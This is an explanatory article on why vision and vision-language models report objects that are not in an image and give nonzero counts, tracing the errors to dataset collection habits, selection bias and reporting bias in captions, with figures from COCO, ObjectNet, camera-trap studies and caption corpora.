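# How dataset collection habits make vision models report absent objects and nonzero counts

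## What do these errors look like, and what terms describe them?

Object hallucination is a model's report of an object that is not in the image. It occurs in image-captioning programs, in programs that answer questions about images, and in the vision-language models that now do both jobs. A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, or scores how well a text fits an image. A captioning program may mention sheep when describing an empty field, and a question-answering program may reply "two" when someone asks how many giraffes are in a photograph of a car park. One explanation is that the people who made the training data photographed, posted, described and asked about things that were there, so the data contain few records of absence and a model trained on them gets little training in answering "none".

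Many of the familiar examples come from Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who collects machine-learning mistakes on her blog, AI Weirdness. In March 2018 she gave landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's image-recognition service. Her post (2018), reprinted in the magazine Nautilus as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), shows a green hillside that Azure captioned and tagged with sheep. Shane zoomed in and found none. Azure also tagged sheep in a second photograph; there had been sheep nearby when she took it, but none in the frame. The same thing happened with every landscape of this type that she tried. Her explanation was that many of the hand-labelled training images contained sheep, and the model had attached the word to "a sort of treeless grassiness" instead of the animal.

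When sheep and goats appeared in unusual places or colors, the software made the opposite mistake and failed to recognize them. It labeled sheep indoors as cats, and orange-painted sheep as flowers. It labeled sheep on leashes as dogs, along with sheep or goats in a person's arms. It labeled goats in trees as birds, or possibly giraffes. Some of these labels may not have come from Azure, because Shane used a different program, NeuralTalk2, for most of the examples she gathered on Twitter.

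She later described a more controlled test in G-Research's *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane (Talk and Q&A)* (2023). An image tagger had accurately described a holiday photograph from Scotland, including its sheep. She erased every sheep in Photoshop and resubmitted the picture, but the caption and tags did not change. The test covers only one photograph and one tagger, but it is closer to an experiment than the other examples because only the sheep differed between the two versions. The landscape alone was enough for the tagger to output "sheep", and the examples of sheep in kitchens and cars suggest that taggers sometimes failed to identify sheep that were plainly visible.

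Shane noted in a separate post on AI Weirdness that Visual Chatbot, an academic demonstration program that captions an image and then answers questions about it, did not report phantom sheep. It did report animals among bare rocks, and it captioned a stick lying on dirt "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow". Shane guessed that most of its training images "have something in them", such as a bird, a person or some other animal, and that it may never have been trained on a picture of rocks alone.

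Visual Chatbot also made the counting error. Just before her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* came out in November 2019, Shane told Business101 that the system had learned from questions people asked and answered about photos. Nobody had ever asked how many giraffes there were when the answer was zero, she said, so it always gave a nonzero number. In the 2023 talk, she said more carefully that people "didn't tend to" ask the question when the answer was zero, and that the program "almost always" answered that there was at least one giraffe. Her later wording is preferable. Shane published no tally of the answers or count of the questions in the training set, so at this stage the claim is a plausible interpretation of some odd conversations.

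All of these examples are anecdotes about old programs, and Shane has been open about picking them because they are funny. They can show that an error exists, but not how often it happens. The giraffe story is the weakest. In her 2018 post, Shane says only that Azure was somewhat notorious for seeing giraffes everywhere, owing to a "rumored overabundance of giraffes in the original dataset". The rumour may be right, but she gives no figures for it.

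Newer models have made errors that look related. In August 2023, Shane tried two vision-language models that then ranked fairly high on the leaderboards. *AI vs a giraffe with no spots*, on AI Weirdness, calls this a "very brief and entirely unscientific experiment". Given a photograph of a young giraffe by a zoo fence, InstructBLIP described the giraffe but added two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella lying on the ground. The other model, MMICL, at one point described the same animal as a close-up of a hand holding a tennis racket. In the G-Research talk, Shane mentions that Google's chatbot Bard added a cherry, a white plate and parsley when describing her very simple cartoon of a pie. These models are also three years old now, and their errors provide little evidence of how often current models make similar ones.

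### How the models learn

A captioner learns from pairs, each consisting of an image and a sentence that a person wrote about it. One part of the program, the image encoder, turns the pixels into a list of numbers. Another part writes the caption a word at a time, and at each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image and on the words so far. During training the program runs through the pairs again and again, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings so that the word the person actually wrote next becomes more probable. For an image $I$ and a caption of words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the quantity to make small is

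$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I).$$

The sum shrinks as the model puts more probability on the person's words. No term in it measures whether a word corresponds to something in the picture. If most of the green hillsides in the training set have sheep on them and in their captions, the model can do well on those examples by making "sheep" probable whenever the image is green, without locating an animal. An empty hillside would penalize this habit, but only if someone photographed one and the photo was included in the training set. A tagger works similarly, but it scores each label on a fixed list separately.

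Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, and also the name of a family of datasets for that task. Each training example consists of an image, a question and a person's answer. Many VQA systems from the time of Shane's early tests treated the task as multiple choice, picking from a long list of the most common answers in the training data. Visual Chatbot is a related system that also takes into account the earlier turns of the conversation. Paid workers produced its training dialogues by asking and answering questions about images.

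Developers today usually build a vision-language model by joining an image encoder, trained on an enormous number of web images and their accompanying text, to a large language model, trained to predict the next word across a great deal of writing. They train the combination on captions, then on questions and instructions with suitable responses. Some developers instead train on images and text together from the start. Often, people or other programs then grade the model's answers, and further training favours the ones with higher grades. A grader who notices an invented umbrella can mark the answer down, a check that imitating captions doesn't provide. But the grader has to notice it, and the model has still learned from a very large body of text in which people mostly mention what they can see.

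### Training distribution, base rate and prior

The *training distribution* is how often each combination of image, question and answer occurs in the training data. A *base rate* is how often something occurs in a stated population, such as all training images or all images a model is given in use. A base rate for giraffes is therefore meaningless unless the population is named, and many of the problems in this subject come from using one population in place of another.

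A *prior* is the probability a model gives an answer before it takes the particular image into account. One could measure it roughly by covering a photograph, asking how many giraffes are in it, and seeing how the model spreads its probability over "none", "one", "two" and so on. That spread can only come from training, so the prior tends to follow the base rates of the training set, even if the base rates elsewhere are different. Clear evidence from the image should then change the probabilities substantially. When the image is ambiguous, or the model extracts little from it, the answer stays near the prior.

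*How many giraffes?* (2019), a review of Shane's book on a statistics blog, gives a medical example of what happens when base rates differ between two populations. Researchers developing a screening test for a disease such as pancreatic cancer first try it on samples of which half come from people with the disease. The test looks good on these samples, but it "will fail dismally" on a representative group of people, nearly all of them healthy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 500 ill and 500 healthy people, it flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the healthy, so nine flags in ten are right. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but only one ill person among 1,000, it flags about 100 healthy people and at most one ill person, so about one flag in a hundred is right.

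The reviewer brings this up to correct something in the book. Shane treats class imbalance, where one answer is far more common than another, as an obstacle to training, because a program that rates random sandwich recipes can get the lowest error rate by calling them all awful. One fix she mentions is a training set with about as many edible sandwiches as inedible ones. The reviewer replies that the imbalance is often real, since random sandwiches are nearly all awful, and that a program trained on the balanced set will make more errors in real life than one trained on the unfiltered set. The reviewer prefers to leave the data alone and tell the program how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake. The same argument applies to giraffes, because a photograph collection can raise the share of a rare thing just as the medical researchers do, but without anyone deciding to do it or recording by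 how much.

### Three different errors

The anecdotes run together three errors with different causes.

In a *setting error*, the model names an object because the surroundings suggest it. A clear example is Azure reporting sheep on green hillsides that had none. The model has learned a co-occurrence, meaning how often two objects, or an object and a setting, appear together in the training data. The relevant quantity is the conditional probability $p(\text{sheep} \mid \text{green hillside})$, which can be high even if sheep are uncommon in the dataset as a whole. Shane's test is well suited to detecting this error because it erases the object, leaves the setting, and checks whether the model still names the object.

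In a *frequency error*, the model names an object because that object is common in the dataset, whatever the scene. The relevant probability is the unconditional $p(\text{giraffe})$. In Penumbric's interview *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane described it as the guess an image-recognition program makes when it has little information, roughly on the basis that many earlier images contained giraffes, so this one may too. Frequency errors should therefore appear across unrelated scenes, and more often when the picture is blurred or strange. The tennis racket in the zoo could be one, since nothing about a giraffe enclosure suggests tennis, though a single odd caption could have many causes.

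In a *premise error*, the model answers a question as if whatever the question mentions were present. The nonzero giraffe count is an example. Unlike the other two errors, this one depends on the question's wording. A model might describe a car park without mentioning a giraffe, yet answer "one" when asked how many giraffes it contains. The probability of that answer given the question, $p(\text{one} \mid \text{how many giraffes?})$, can be high even if the training set contains hardly any giraffes, as long as the few people who asked about giraffes were looking at some. Visual Chatbot's answers depended on wording. According to AI Weirdness, it answered "no" when asked whether bunnies do fly and "yes" when asked whether they can. It also nearly always answered "yes" to questions of the form "Do these have those?", and so said that bunnies had spaceships.

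A *false-premise question* assumes something untrue of the image, such as "What colour is the car?" when there is no car. "How many giraffes are there?" is a milder case. It doesn't strictly assume that there are giraffes, because "none" is a valid answer, but people seldom ask it unless they see a giraffe or expect one. A model trained on people's questions can therefore learn to expect that the objects they mention are present.

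Some real examples could fit more than one category. When a model labels a goat in a tree as a giraffe, it may be making a frequency error, or a setting error if the dataset's giraffes tend to stand next to trees. Visual Chatbot's report of a bird on a rock could come from a general shortage of empty scenes in the training data or from a particular link between rocks and birds. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Adding photographs of empty hillsides should help reduce false reports of sheep, but it would do very little for a model that was never trained on a "how many" question whose answer was zero.

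### Rare in the world, common in the data

Most people rarely see a giraffe, yet giraffes are common in image datasets. Shane's explanation, as the Chemistry World review of her book puts it, is that the presence of a giraffe is so rare and exciting that a photograph is almost certain. This is a case of selection bias, a difference between a dataset and the world that arises because some cases are likelier to be collected than others. Here the rarity itself makes collection likelier, so exciting things that people seldom see can be common in the data.

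The gap is even wider for counting. A randomly chosen photograph almost always contains zero giraffes, but if Shane is right, the correct answer is almost never zero when someone has asked how many giraffes a photograph contains. A model that accurately learns from photographs with such questions will have the wrong prior for photographs in general.

Whether that prior does harm depends on where people use the model. A strong prior for giraffes is close to correct in an app for visitors at the giraffe house, but on a doorbell camera in Leeds, answers determined by that prior are nearly always wrong.

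## What do people photograph, and what does that leave out?

A prior for giraffes suits the giraffe house because most photographs of giraffes come from places like it. Before a photograph can train a model, somebody has to take it, keep it and post it, and a researcher's search has to find it. Scenes with something in them tend to get through each of these steps more often than empty ones. Visitors photograph the giraffe when it walks out and delete the shots in which it has gone behind the shed. They post the best remaining shot under a title such as "giraffe at feeding time", which a researcher finds by searching for "giraffe". Hardly anyone posts a photograph of a car park titled "no giraffes", so searches don't return it as an example of a place without them.

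These preferences multiply. If "collected" means that a scene has got through all four steps, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{giraffe}\mid\text{collected})}{P(\text{no giraffe}\mid\text{collected})}=\frac{P(\text{giraffe})}{P(\text{no giraffe})}\times\frac{P(\text{collected}\mid\text{giraffe})}{P(\text{collected}\mid\text{no giraffe})}.$$

The last fraction is the product of four ratios, one for each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a giraffe is in view at one moment in a million, and that a scene with a giraffe is ten times more likely than one without to get through each step. The fraction is then 10,000, so about one collected photograph in a hundred contains a giraffe.

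Nobody can measure the first two ratios, because there is no record of the pictures people decided not to take, and the deleted ones are gone. Posting is a little easier to reason about. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) points out that photo-sharing sites such as Flickr hold images that users want to share, and argues that this makes many backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions, as well as partly hidden objects, less likely to appear. Searching is the best documented, since researchers usually publish what they searched for.

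### From Flickr to COCO

Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a good dataset to follow through these steps because its makers described each stage of the collection and its pictures come up throughout this subject. Each picture has five written captions, and the dialogues that trained Visual Chatbot are about COCO photographs.

To choose which objects to label in *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) compiled 272 candidates from the older dataset PASCAL VOC and a list of frequent words for visible things. They also asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they could see, and included those answers in the 272. The researchers voted on each candidate based on how common, useful and distinct from the others it was. They tried to balance groups such as animals and furniture, and dropped categories for which they would struggle to find 5,000 examples. They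 ended with 91 categories and released labels for 80 of them in 2014. The categories included giraffes, zebras, elephants and bears, but not pigs, goats or deer. The votes may account for most of that, but the 5,000-example rule favours whatever people already like to photograph.

Lin and colleagues labelled only "things", which a person can count, and left out "stuff" such as grass, sky and street. None of the object labels therefore apply to anything on an empty hillside.

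Next they searched Flickr. A search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", or for an object together with one of 40 scenes, such as a valley, mountain or farm. They kept at most five pictures that one photographer had shot within a short time. Paid workers then looked through grids of 128 candidates and removed "invalid or iconic images". An iconic image might show a single large object in the middle of the frame or a postcard-like view of a place, usually without people. For categories that rarely appear with others, the researchers searched for the object alone and applied a similar filter.

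The resulting COCO images are busy, averaging 3.5 categories and 7.7 labelled objects. Only 10% have a single category, against over 60% in PASCAL VOC and in ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Nearly every collection step made empty scenes less likely. Each query named an object, and the filter removed scenic views, so a bare hillside could get in only by accident. By the counts on Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of image datasets, 1,069 of the 123,287 training and validation images in the 2017 edition (under 1%) have no labelled object, while 66,808 (54%) show a person. Some of the images without labels may well show objects that COCO has no category for, such as goats.

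COCO's category labels also record which of its categories are absent from each picture. Eight workers checked each picture for every group of categories, and a category was kept if any of them marked it. Lin and colleagues estimate that this caught over 99% of the categories present, so a COCO picture with no giraffe label almost certainly has no giraffe. A captioner doesn't get this information, because it learns from the captions, and people rarely write down what a picture lacks.

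### Whether COCO has too many giraffes

The 2017 edition of COCO has 118,287 training images, according to *COCO 2017*, a page in the software company Voxel51's documentation. In the official annotations, roughly 2,550 of these images contain a giraffe (2.2%) and roughly 1,530 contain a sheep (1.3%). Because of selection bias, giraffes appear in more of the images than sheep do, although the world has thousands of times as many sheep.

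That is still less common than the rumour Shane repeated about Azure suggests. One image in 46 is far too few to make "giraffe" a sensible default, and a model that used only these frequencies would predict "person". The rumour may also have concerned some other dataset, since Shane did not name it. COCO's counts support the claim that giraffes are much more common in datasets than in most people's lives, but not the stronger claim that their frequency alone would make a model report them everywhere.

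Whether a model reports sheep that aren't there depends on how often sheep and green hillsides appear together. COCO's object labels don't mark grass, so they can't be used to count this, but the captions give some idea. One training image, originally from Flickr, has five captions in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Four name sheep, the fifth says "many animals", and all five mention the setting, in phrases such as "a lush green landscape" and "an open grassy field".

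### Datasets that a classifier can tell apart

Lin and colleagues avoided iconic images partly because *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) had given evidence that models trained on less tidy pictures transfer better to other datasets. Torralba and Efros first took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. It got 39% right, where guessing would have given 8%. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visible world, it should have done little better than guessing. They then used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and a classifier still got 61%, against 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

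Torralba and Efros suggest several causes of dataset bias. *Selection bias* arises when a dataset contains mostly particular kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. *Capture bias* comes from photographers' habits, such as nearly always putting the object in the middle of the frame. In a Google image search for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. *Negative-set bias* concerns the images used as examples without the object. Someone who trains a car classifier needs pictures without cars, and those few pictures have to represent the rest of the world. Torralba and Efros also mention *label bias*, which arises when one person labels something "grass" and another labels it "lawn".

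To see how much this matters, they trained a classifier on each of six datasets to find images containing a car, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without from each, and tested every classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one.

| Training dataset | Score on the same dataset | Mean score on the other five |
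|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 |

On average, scores roughly halved when the test pictures came from a different dataset. Part of the drop came from differences in difficulty. Caltech-101 was so easy that classifiers trained on it started from a high score, while person classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC or ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on their own, because some of the others were easier. The training sets were also small and the methods predated the spread of deep learning, so a current model would probably score differently. The ability to tell which dataset a picture came from is harder to explain away, since all the datasets were supposed to show the same world and most of their images came from the internet.

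The negative-set experiment is the most relevant to phantom objects. Torralba and Efros trained car detectors on each dataset as before, but tested them with negative examples pooled from all six. The number of negatives stayed the same, so chance performance did too. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL VOC. These detectors evidently mistook some things in the other datasets for cars, having never been trained to reject them. ImageNet's detector did slightly better on the pooled negatives, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's own negatives, and Caltech-101's score did not change. A narrow set of negative examples can therefore produce false detections, but it did so in only some of the datasets.

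They also raise a problem they could not test. In PASCAL VOC's pictures, boats are in water, so a classifier could find all the boats by finding water. They write that only a large number of pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats would push "the lazy classifier into doing the right thing". Checking whether a dataset has enough such pictures would require huge amounts of labelled, unbiased negative data, which nobody had. Azure's sheep are an example of the same problem on land.

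Comparing a dataset with the real world requires a sample of the real world, which would be another dataset, possibly with its own biases. Torralba and Efros therefore compared datasets with one another instead. Two later kinds of collection go further by taking some of the choices away from the photographer.

### Household objects in the wrong room

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object they had from a short list. An animation on the worker's phone then showed how to turn the object and what angle to photograph it from, and instructions named the room. The researchers chose each combination at random from 50 rotations, three viewpoints and four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom). They described almost every object in words rather than showing a picture, so that workers would not look for a typical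 example. Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. They discarded 23% because people who didn't have the object had photographed one on a screen.

Barbu and colleagues then tested six image classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Performance was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 named the object correctly in only 29% of the photographs, while people did so in around 95% in a preliminary check with seven annotators. Extra training on ObjectNet pictures helped less than it usually does on a new dataset. Training on eight photographs of each kind of object raised ResNet-152's accuracy to 39%, and training on 64 of each raised it to 50%.

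The share of the drop that comes from the unusual settings is less certain. Barbu and colleagues report that accuracy differed by 15% between the best and worst rooms, 20% between rotations and 15% between viewpoints, and that choosing only the favourable conditions mostly restored the usual scores. But they ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging. With about 40 photographs of each kind of object per room, chance alone would make the best room beat the worst by several points, perhaps ten. The overall drop doesn't depend on this ranking, and it is consistent with taggers labelling sheep indoors as cats. However, the classifiers tested are now at least eight years old.

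ObjectNet also keeps the largest choice in dataset collection, which is to photograph objects that are present. Every photograph in it shows an object that somebody fetched for the purpose. It can test whether a model recognizes a chair lying on its back in a washroom, but it has no pictures taken to show a washroom without a chair.

### Cameras that nobody holds

Camera traps do photograph empty scenes. They are automatic cameras that ecologists fix to trees or poles and leave for weeks. A sensor triggers the camera when something warm moves, but grass waving in the heat can trigger it too. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes 225 such cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. By 2013 they had produced 1.2 million image sets, each a burst of one to three photographs. Volunteers on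 a public website found animals in 322,653 of the sets, and the other 73% were empty.

A high share of empty images is normal for camera traps. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2021) report in *An automatic method for removing empty camera trap images using ensemble learning* that 77.86% of 268,484 images from 135 sites on Lasha Mountain in Yunnan, China, were empty. Snapshot Serengeti has since grown to about 7 million images, and *Copy-Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images* (2025) describes it as the largest camera-trap dataset available.

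The volunteers found giraffes in 8,386 of the Serengeti image sets, or 0.7% of the total. The share of COCO training images with a giraffe is about three times as high, even though the Serengeti cameras were placed where giraffes live. Excluding the empty sets raises the Serengeti share to 2.6%, slightly above COCO's. The two collections differ in too many ways for the match to mean much, but the rise from 0.7% to 2.6% shows how far discarding empty pictures can move a base rate.

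Camera traps also sample the world selectively. Swanson and colleagues wanted pictures of animals, so they avoided trees surrounded by tall grass, trimmed the grass in front of the lens and set the sensors to low sensitivity to reduce the number of empty frames. A camera that fired at fixed times would presumably have recorded even more empty frames. Unusually, the project's volunteers also recorded absences. The website had a "nothing here" button, and an image set was retired as blank if its first five viewers all pressed it. The file of raw classifications includes these judgments, but the file with one agreed answer per image set omits the sets retired as blank, so anyone who trains a model on that second file alone will have almost no examples without an animal.

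Ecologists need software to remove the empty frames, and its false detections directly measure how often it reports phantom animals. The usual tool, MegaDetector, draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles and gives each box a confidence score. Users choose the threshold above which a box counts. *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Leorna and Brinkman in Arctic Alaska. At a threshold of 0.25, MegaDetector reported something in 16% of the empty frames and missed 69% of the frames with animals. At 0.75, the false reports fell to 5%, but the misses rose to 75%.

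Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on this by using information that a single photograph doesn't contain. One of their methods discounts faint detections that stay in exactly the same place from one frame to the next, as a stump would, and compares the suspicious region with the same region in a nearby frame already judged empty. They tested it on four datasets. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

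| Dataset | Frames that were empty | Empty frames wrongly flagged | Flagged frames that were empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camdeboo, South Africa | 46% | 8.1% | 7% |
| Lasha Mountain, China | 65% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Enonkishu, Kenya | 67% | 4.9% | 9% |
| Kgalagadi, Botswana | 79% | 5.6% | 18% |

The software made fewer false reports per empty frame in Kgalagadi than in Camdeboo, but a larger share of its reports there were wrong because a smaller share of the frames contained animals. A second method, which trains an extra classifier on MegaDetector's most confident answers, cut the rate of false reports to between 0.4% and 2.6% but missed more animals on every dataset. When Zhang and colleagues accepted only answers that both methods agreed on, the rate of false reports fell below 1%, and 7–9% of the images were left for a person to check.

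MegaDetector's training data included the three African datasets but not the photographs from Lasha Mountain. Under the frame-comparison method, Lasha Mountain had the highest false detection rate of the four, but the rate for Camdeboo, one of the African datasets, was almost the same. Training on pictures from a place therefore did not by itself stop the software from reporting animals in that place's empty frames, which suggests that unfamiliar scenery was not the only cause of false detections.

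## Why do captions rarely say that something is absent?

Even when a picture of an empty hillside gets into a dataset, its caption will probably mention the grass and the clouds but not the lack of sheep. This is an example of reporting bias, the difference between how often things are true or visible and how often people mention them. Reporting bias affects the captions, whereas selection bias affects which pictures get into the dataset.

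The term "reporting bias" comes from research on programs that extract facts from text. These programs usually treat a statement as more likely to be true the more often people write it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, checked this approach against Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, so a program that relied on these counts would estimate that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. It would also estimate that people are late about 15 times as often as they are on time.

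The ratio depends on the counting method. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general statements such as "a person may breathe". Run on a different collection of books, news and blogs, Knext produced the statement about breathing 41,215 times and the one about murder only 16,890 times. This is partly because Knext discards any statement about murder that lacks a victim. Neither ratio is close to the true one, since everyone breathes thousands of times a day.

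Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what their readers already expect, as well as unusual facts that are too trivial to matter. Most absences are both expected and trivial. Gordon and Van Durme's example of a denial worth writing, "The tree had no branches", qualifies only because trees usually have branches.

### Parrots and cats

The philosopher Paul Grice gave a more general account of what people leave unsaid. He proposed that people in a conversation cooperate and expect one another to follow certain maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists these as giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), trying to say what is true (quality), being relevant (relation), and being clear (manner).

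In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) apply these maxims to captions. Nobody captions a photograph of a cat and a dog "there are no parrots". The sentence is true, but it gives more information than a description needs, and a reader would wonder why the writer mentioned parrots. Kamath and colleagues put this undue emphasis under the maxim of quality, though relation seems a better fit. They also cite psycholinguistic work suggesting that people process negative sentences more slowly and with more effort than positive ones. Any photograph also lacks so many things that a writer would have no clear reason to mention some and not others.

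Captions also tend to omit exact counts, though less often than absences, because "six cats" tells most readers hardly anything more than "a group of cats" and the writer has to count them. In conversation, a question can make the number or the absence worth stating. If someone has just asked whether the parrot got into the photo, "there are no parrots" is a helpful answer. Linguists call such a question the question under discussion, and paid caption writers usually don't have one.

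There is some evidence that effort matters. Berger, Frermann and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions*, examined 2.9 million captions written by native speakers in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. For COCO pictures, people used numbers (from two upwards) more often as the count of labelled objects rose to four, and less often after that. Their use of expressions such as "some" and "a few" kept rising. Four is also about the largest number of objects that people can recognize at a glance without counting. The match is suggestive but loose, because the study counted labelled objects of all kinds together, so a picture with four might show a man, a dog and two chairs.

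They also found that people were most likely to use numbers when a picture showed animals, even after they excluded pictures with only one animal of the kind in question. So captions probably give a model a fair number of examples of two or three giraffes, but almost none of zero giraffes.

### Visible but not mentioned

If a caption doesn't mention an object, the object may be absent, or the writer may have seen it and left it out. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, describe two photographs that both contain a bicycle, which people mentioned in only one of them. People also described a Vespa as yellow but didn't mention the color of some yellow bananas, since bananas are usually yellow.

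Misra and colleagues separate whether an object is visible in an image $I$ from whether a person would mention it:

$$P(\text{mentioned}\mid I)=P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{visible},I)\,P(\text{visible}\mid I)+P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{not visible},I)\,P(\text{not visible}\mid I).$$

Suppose a street scene has a bicycle leaning on a wall in the background, and the pixels make it 95% likely that a bicycle is there (the numbers here are invented). If people mention a background bicycle 20% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there isn't, the probability that a caption mentions a bicycle is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 19%. A model that learns only from captions will learn the 19%, and anyone who reads that number as the chance that a bicycle is present will conclude that there probably isn't one.

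Now suppose the caption for this picture doesn't mention a bicycle. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one is visible anyway is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.95}{0.80\times0.95+0.99\times0.05}\approx 0.94.$$

Leaving a bicycle out of the caption lowers the probability that the picture contains one only from 95% to 94%. Using the picture as a negative example for bicycles would almost certainly give the model a wrong label.

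The same calculation gives a very different result for giraffes. About 2.2% of COCO's training images contain one, and people presumably mention nearly every giraffe they see. If they mention 98% of them, only about one in 2,000 of the images with no giraffe in the caption contains one. So when people nearly always mention a thing, its omission from a caption is quite good evidence that it is absent. This limits how much reporting bias can explain. A captioner trained on many empty hillsides could still learn not to write "sheep" about them, but it would not learn to write "there are no sheep" or to answer "none" when someone asks.

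COCO has both captions and nearly complete object labels, so Misra and colleagues compared the two for 73 kinds of object to measure how much people leave out. People mentioned the most neglected kind about half as often as it appeared, and for many kinds most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

They then trained classifiers on words from the captions and tested them against the object labels. An ordinary classifier, which treats every unmentioned object as absent, had a mean average precision of 63.7. One that estimated visibility and mention separately got 66.8, and one trained on the true labels got 76.3, so separating the two closed about a quarter of the gap. This is difficult because many combinations of visibility and mention predict the same captions. For example, a 19% chance that a caption mentions a bicycle could mean that the bicycle is certainly there and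 people mention it 19% of the time, or that there is a 19% chance it is there and people always mention it. The model has to choose between these using patterns across many images, without labels for which objects are visible.

A more recent measure of omission also counts only things that are present in the image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) defines a caption's coverage as the share of selected visual facts that it expresses. In one example, the annotation starts with 24 visible details and keeps five facts, including a baby and a marker pen. The caption expresses four of the five, so it scores 0.8. A caption could get a perfect score on this example without saying that anything is absent.

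### The absences people do mention

People sometimes mention in a caption that something is missing. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched captions for words such as "no", "not" and "without" and verbs such as "lack". They found 896 matches (0.56% of captions) in Flickr30K, a set of about 31,000 Flickr photographs with five captions each, and 3,339 (0.54%) in COCO.

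They read the Flickr30K sentences and sorted them by use. The largest group contained 488 sentences that noted a salient absence, such as "A man without a shirt playing tennis" or a description of a woman at her graduation without a cap. Another 90 denied an action, such as a child eating without using his hands. Some had little to do with absence, such as one describing a tattoo that read "no regrets". Two of the researchers agreed on the category for 77% of the sentences, so the boundaries between the groups are somewhat unclear.

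In nearly every case the writer seems to have expected something that wasn't there, as with the tree without branches. People expect shirts, and 282 of the sentences were about someone not wearing one. Another 59 were about missing shoes. If all of these belong among the 488 salient absences, only about 150 of some 158,000 captions mention any other missing object. A model could learn from these captions that "without a shirt" goes with a bare chest, but it would have very few examples for learning what a field without sheep looks like.

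Even when an absence was striking enough for one person to mention, the others who captioned the photograph usually did not mention it. Of the 764 Flickr30K photographs with any negation in their captions, 659 had it in only one of their five captions. The instructions may have contributed, since workers were supposed to describe only what they could see. That would reduce mentions of absence even if Grice's account of conversation were wrong.

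Dutch, German and Chinese captions also rarely say that something is absent. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared 5,070 captions per language for the same 1,014 photographs and found explicit negations in 11 Dutch, 20 German and 27 English captions. The paper describes these rates as approximately the same, although the English count is more than twice the Dutch one. In the larger collections that Berger and colleagues studied, negation words appeared in 0.46% of English captions, 0.24% of German ones and 0.02% of Chinese ones. The photographs and instructions differed between those collections, so the gaps may not come from the languages.

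### How rare counting and negation are in training data

Kamath and colleagues made the most extensive count, searching four bodies of text. The first, LAION-2B, pairs roughly two billion web images with their alt text, the short description a web page supplies for an image. Developers used it to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. The others were COCO's captions and the full training mixtures for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, two models that generate text. Molmo's mixture includes PixMo, for which people talked about each picture for a full minute.

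To find counting, Kamath and colleagues searched for the numbers two to ten, as words and digits. To find negation, they searched for "not" and "n't". Many matches had nothing to do with the picture, so they read 100 matching texts for each kind of reasoning in each collection and judged whether each text counted or negated something visible. They then estimated how common each kind was by multiplying the share of texts with a match by the share of matches that were genuine. In LAION-2B, 8.8% of texts contained one of the numbers, and the published figures imply that about 19 of the 100 texts they read were real counts, which gives an estimate of 1.7% of all texts.

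| Training text | Contains a number from two to ten | Estimated real counting | Contains "not" or "n't" | Estimated real negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 8.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 10.8% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Molmo | 28.8% | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.2% |

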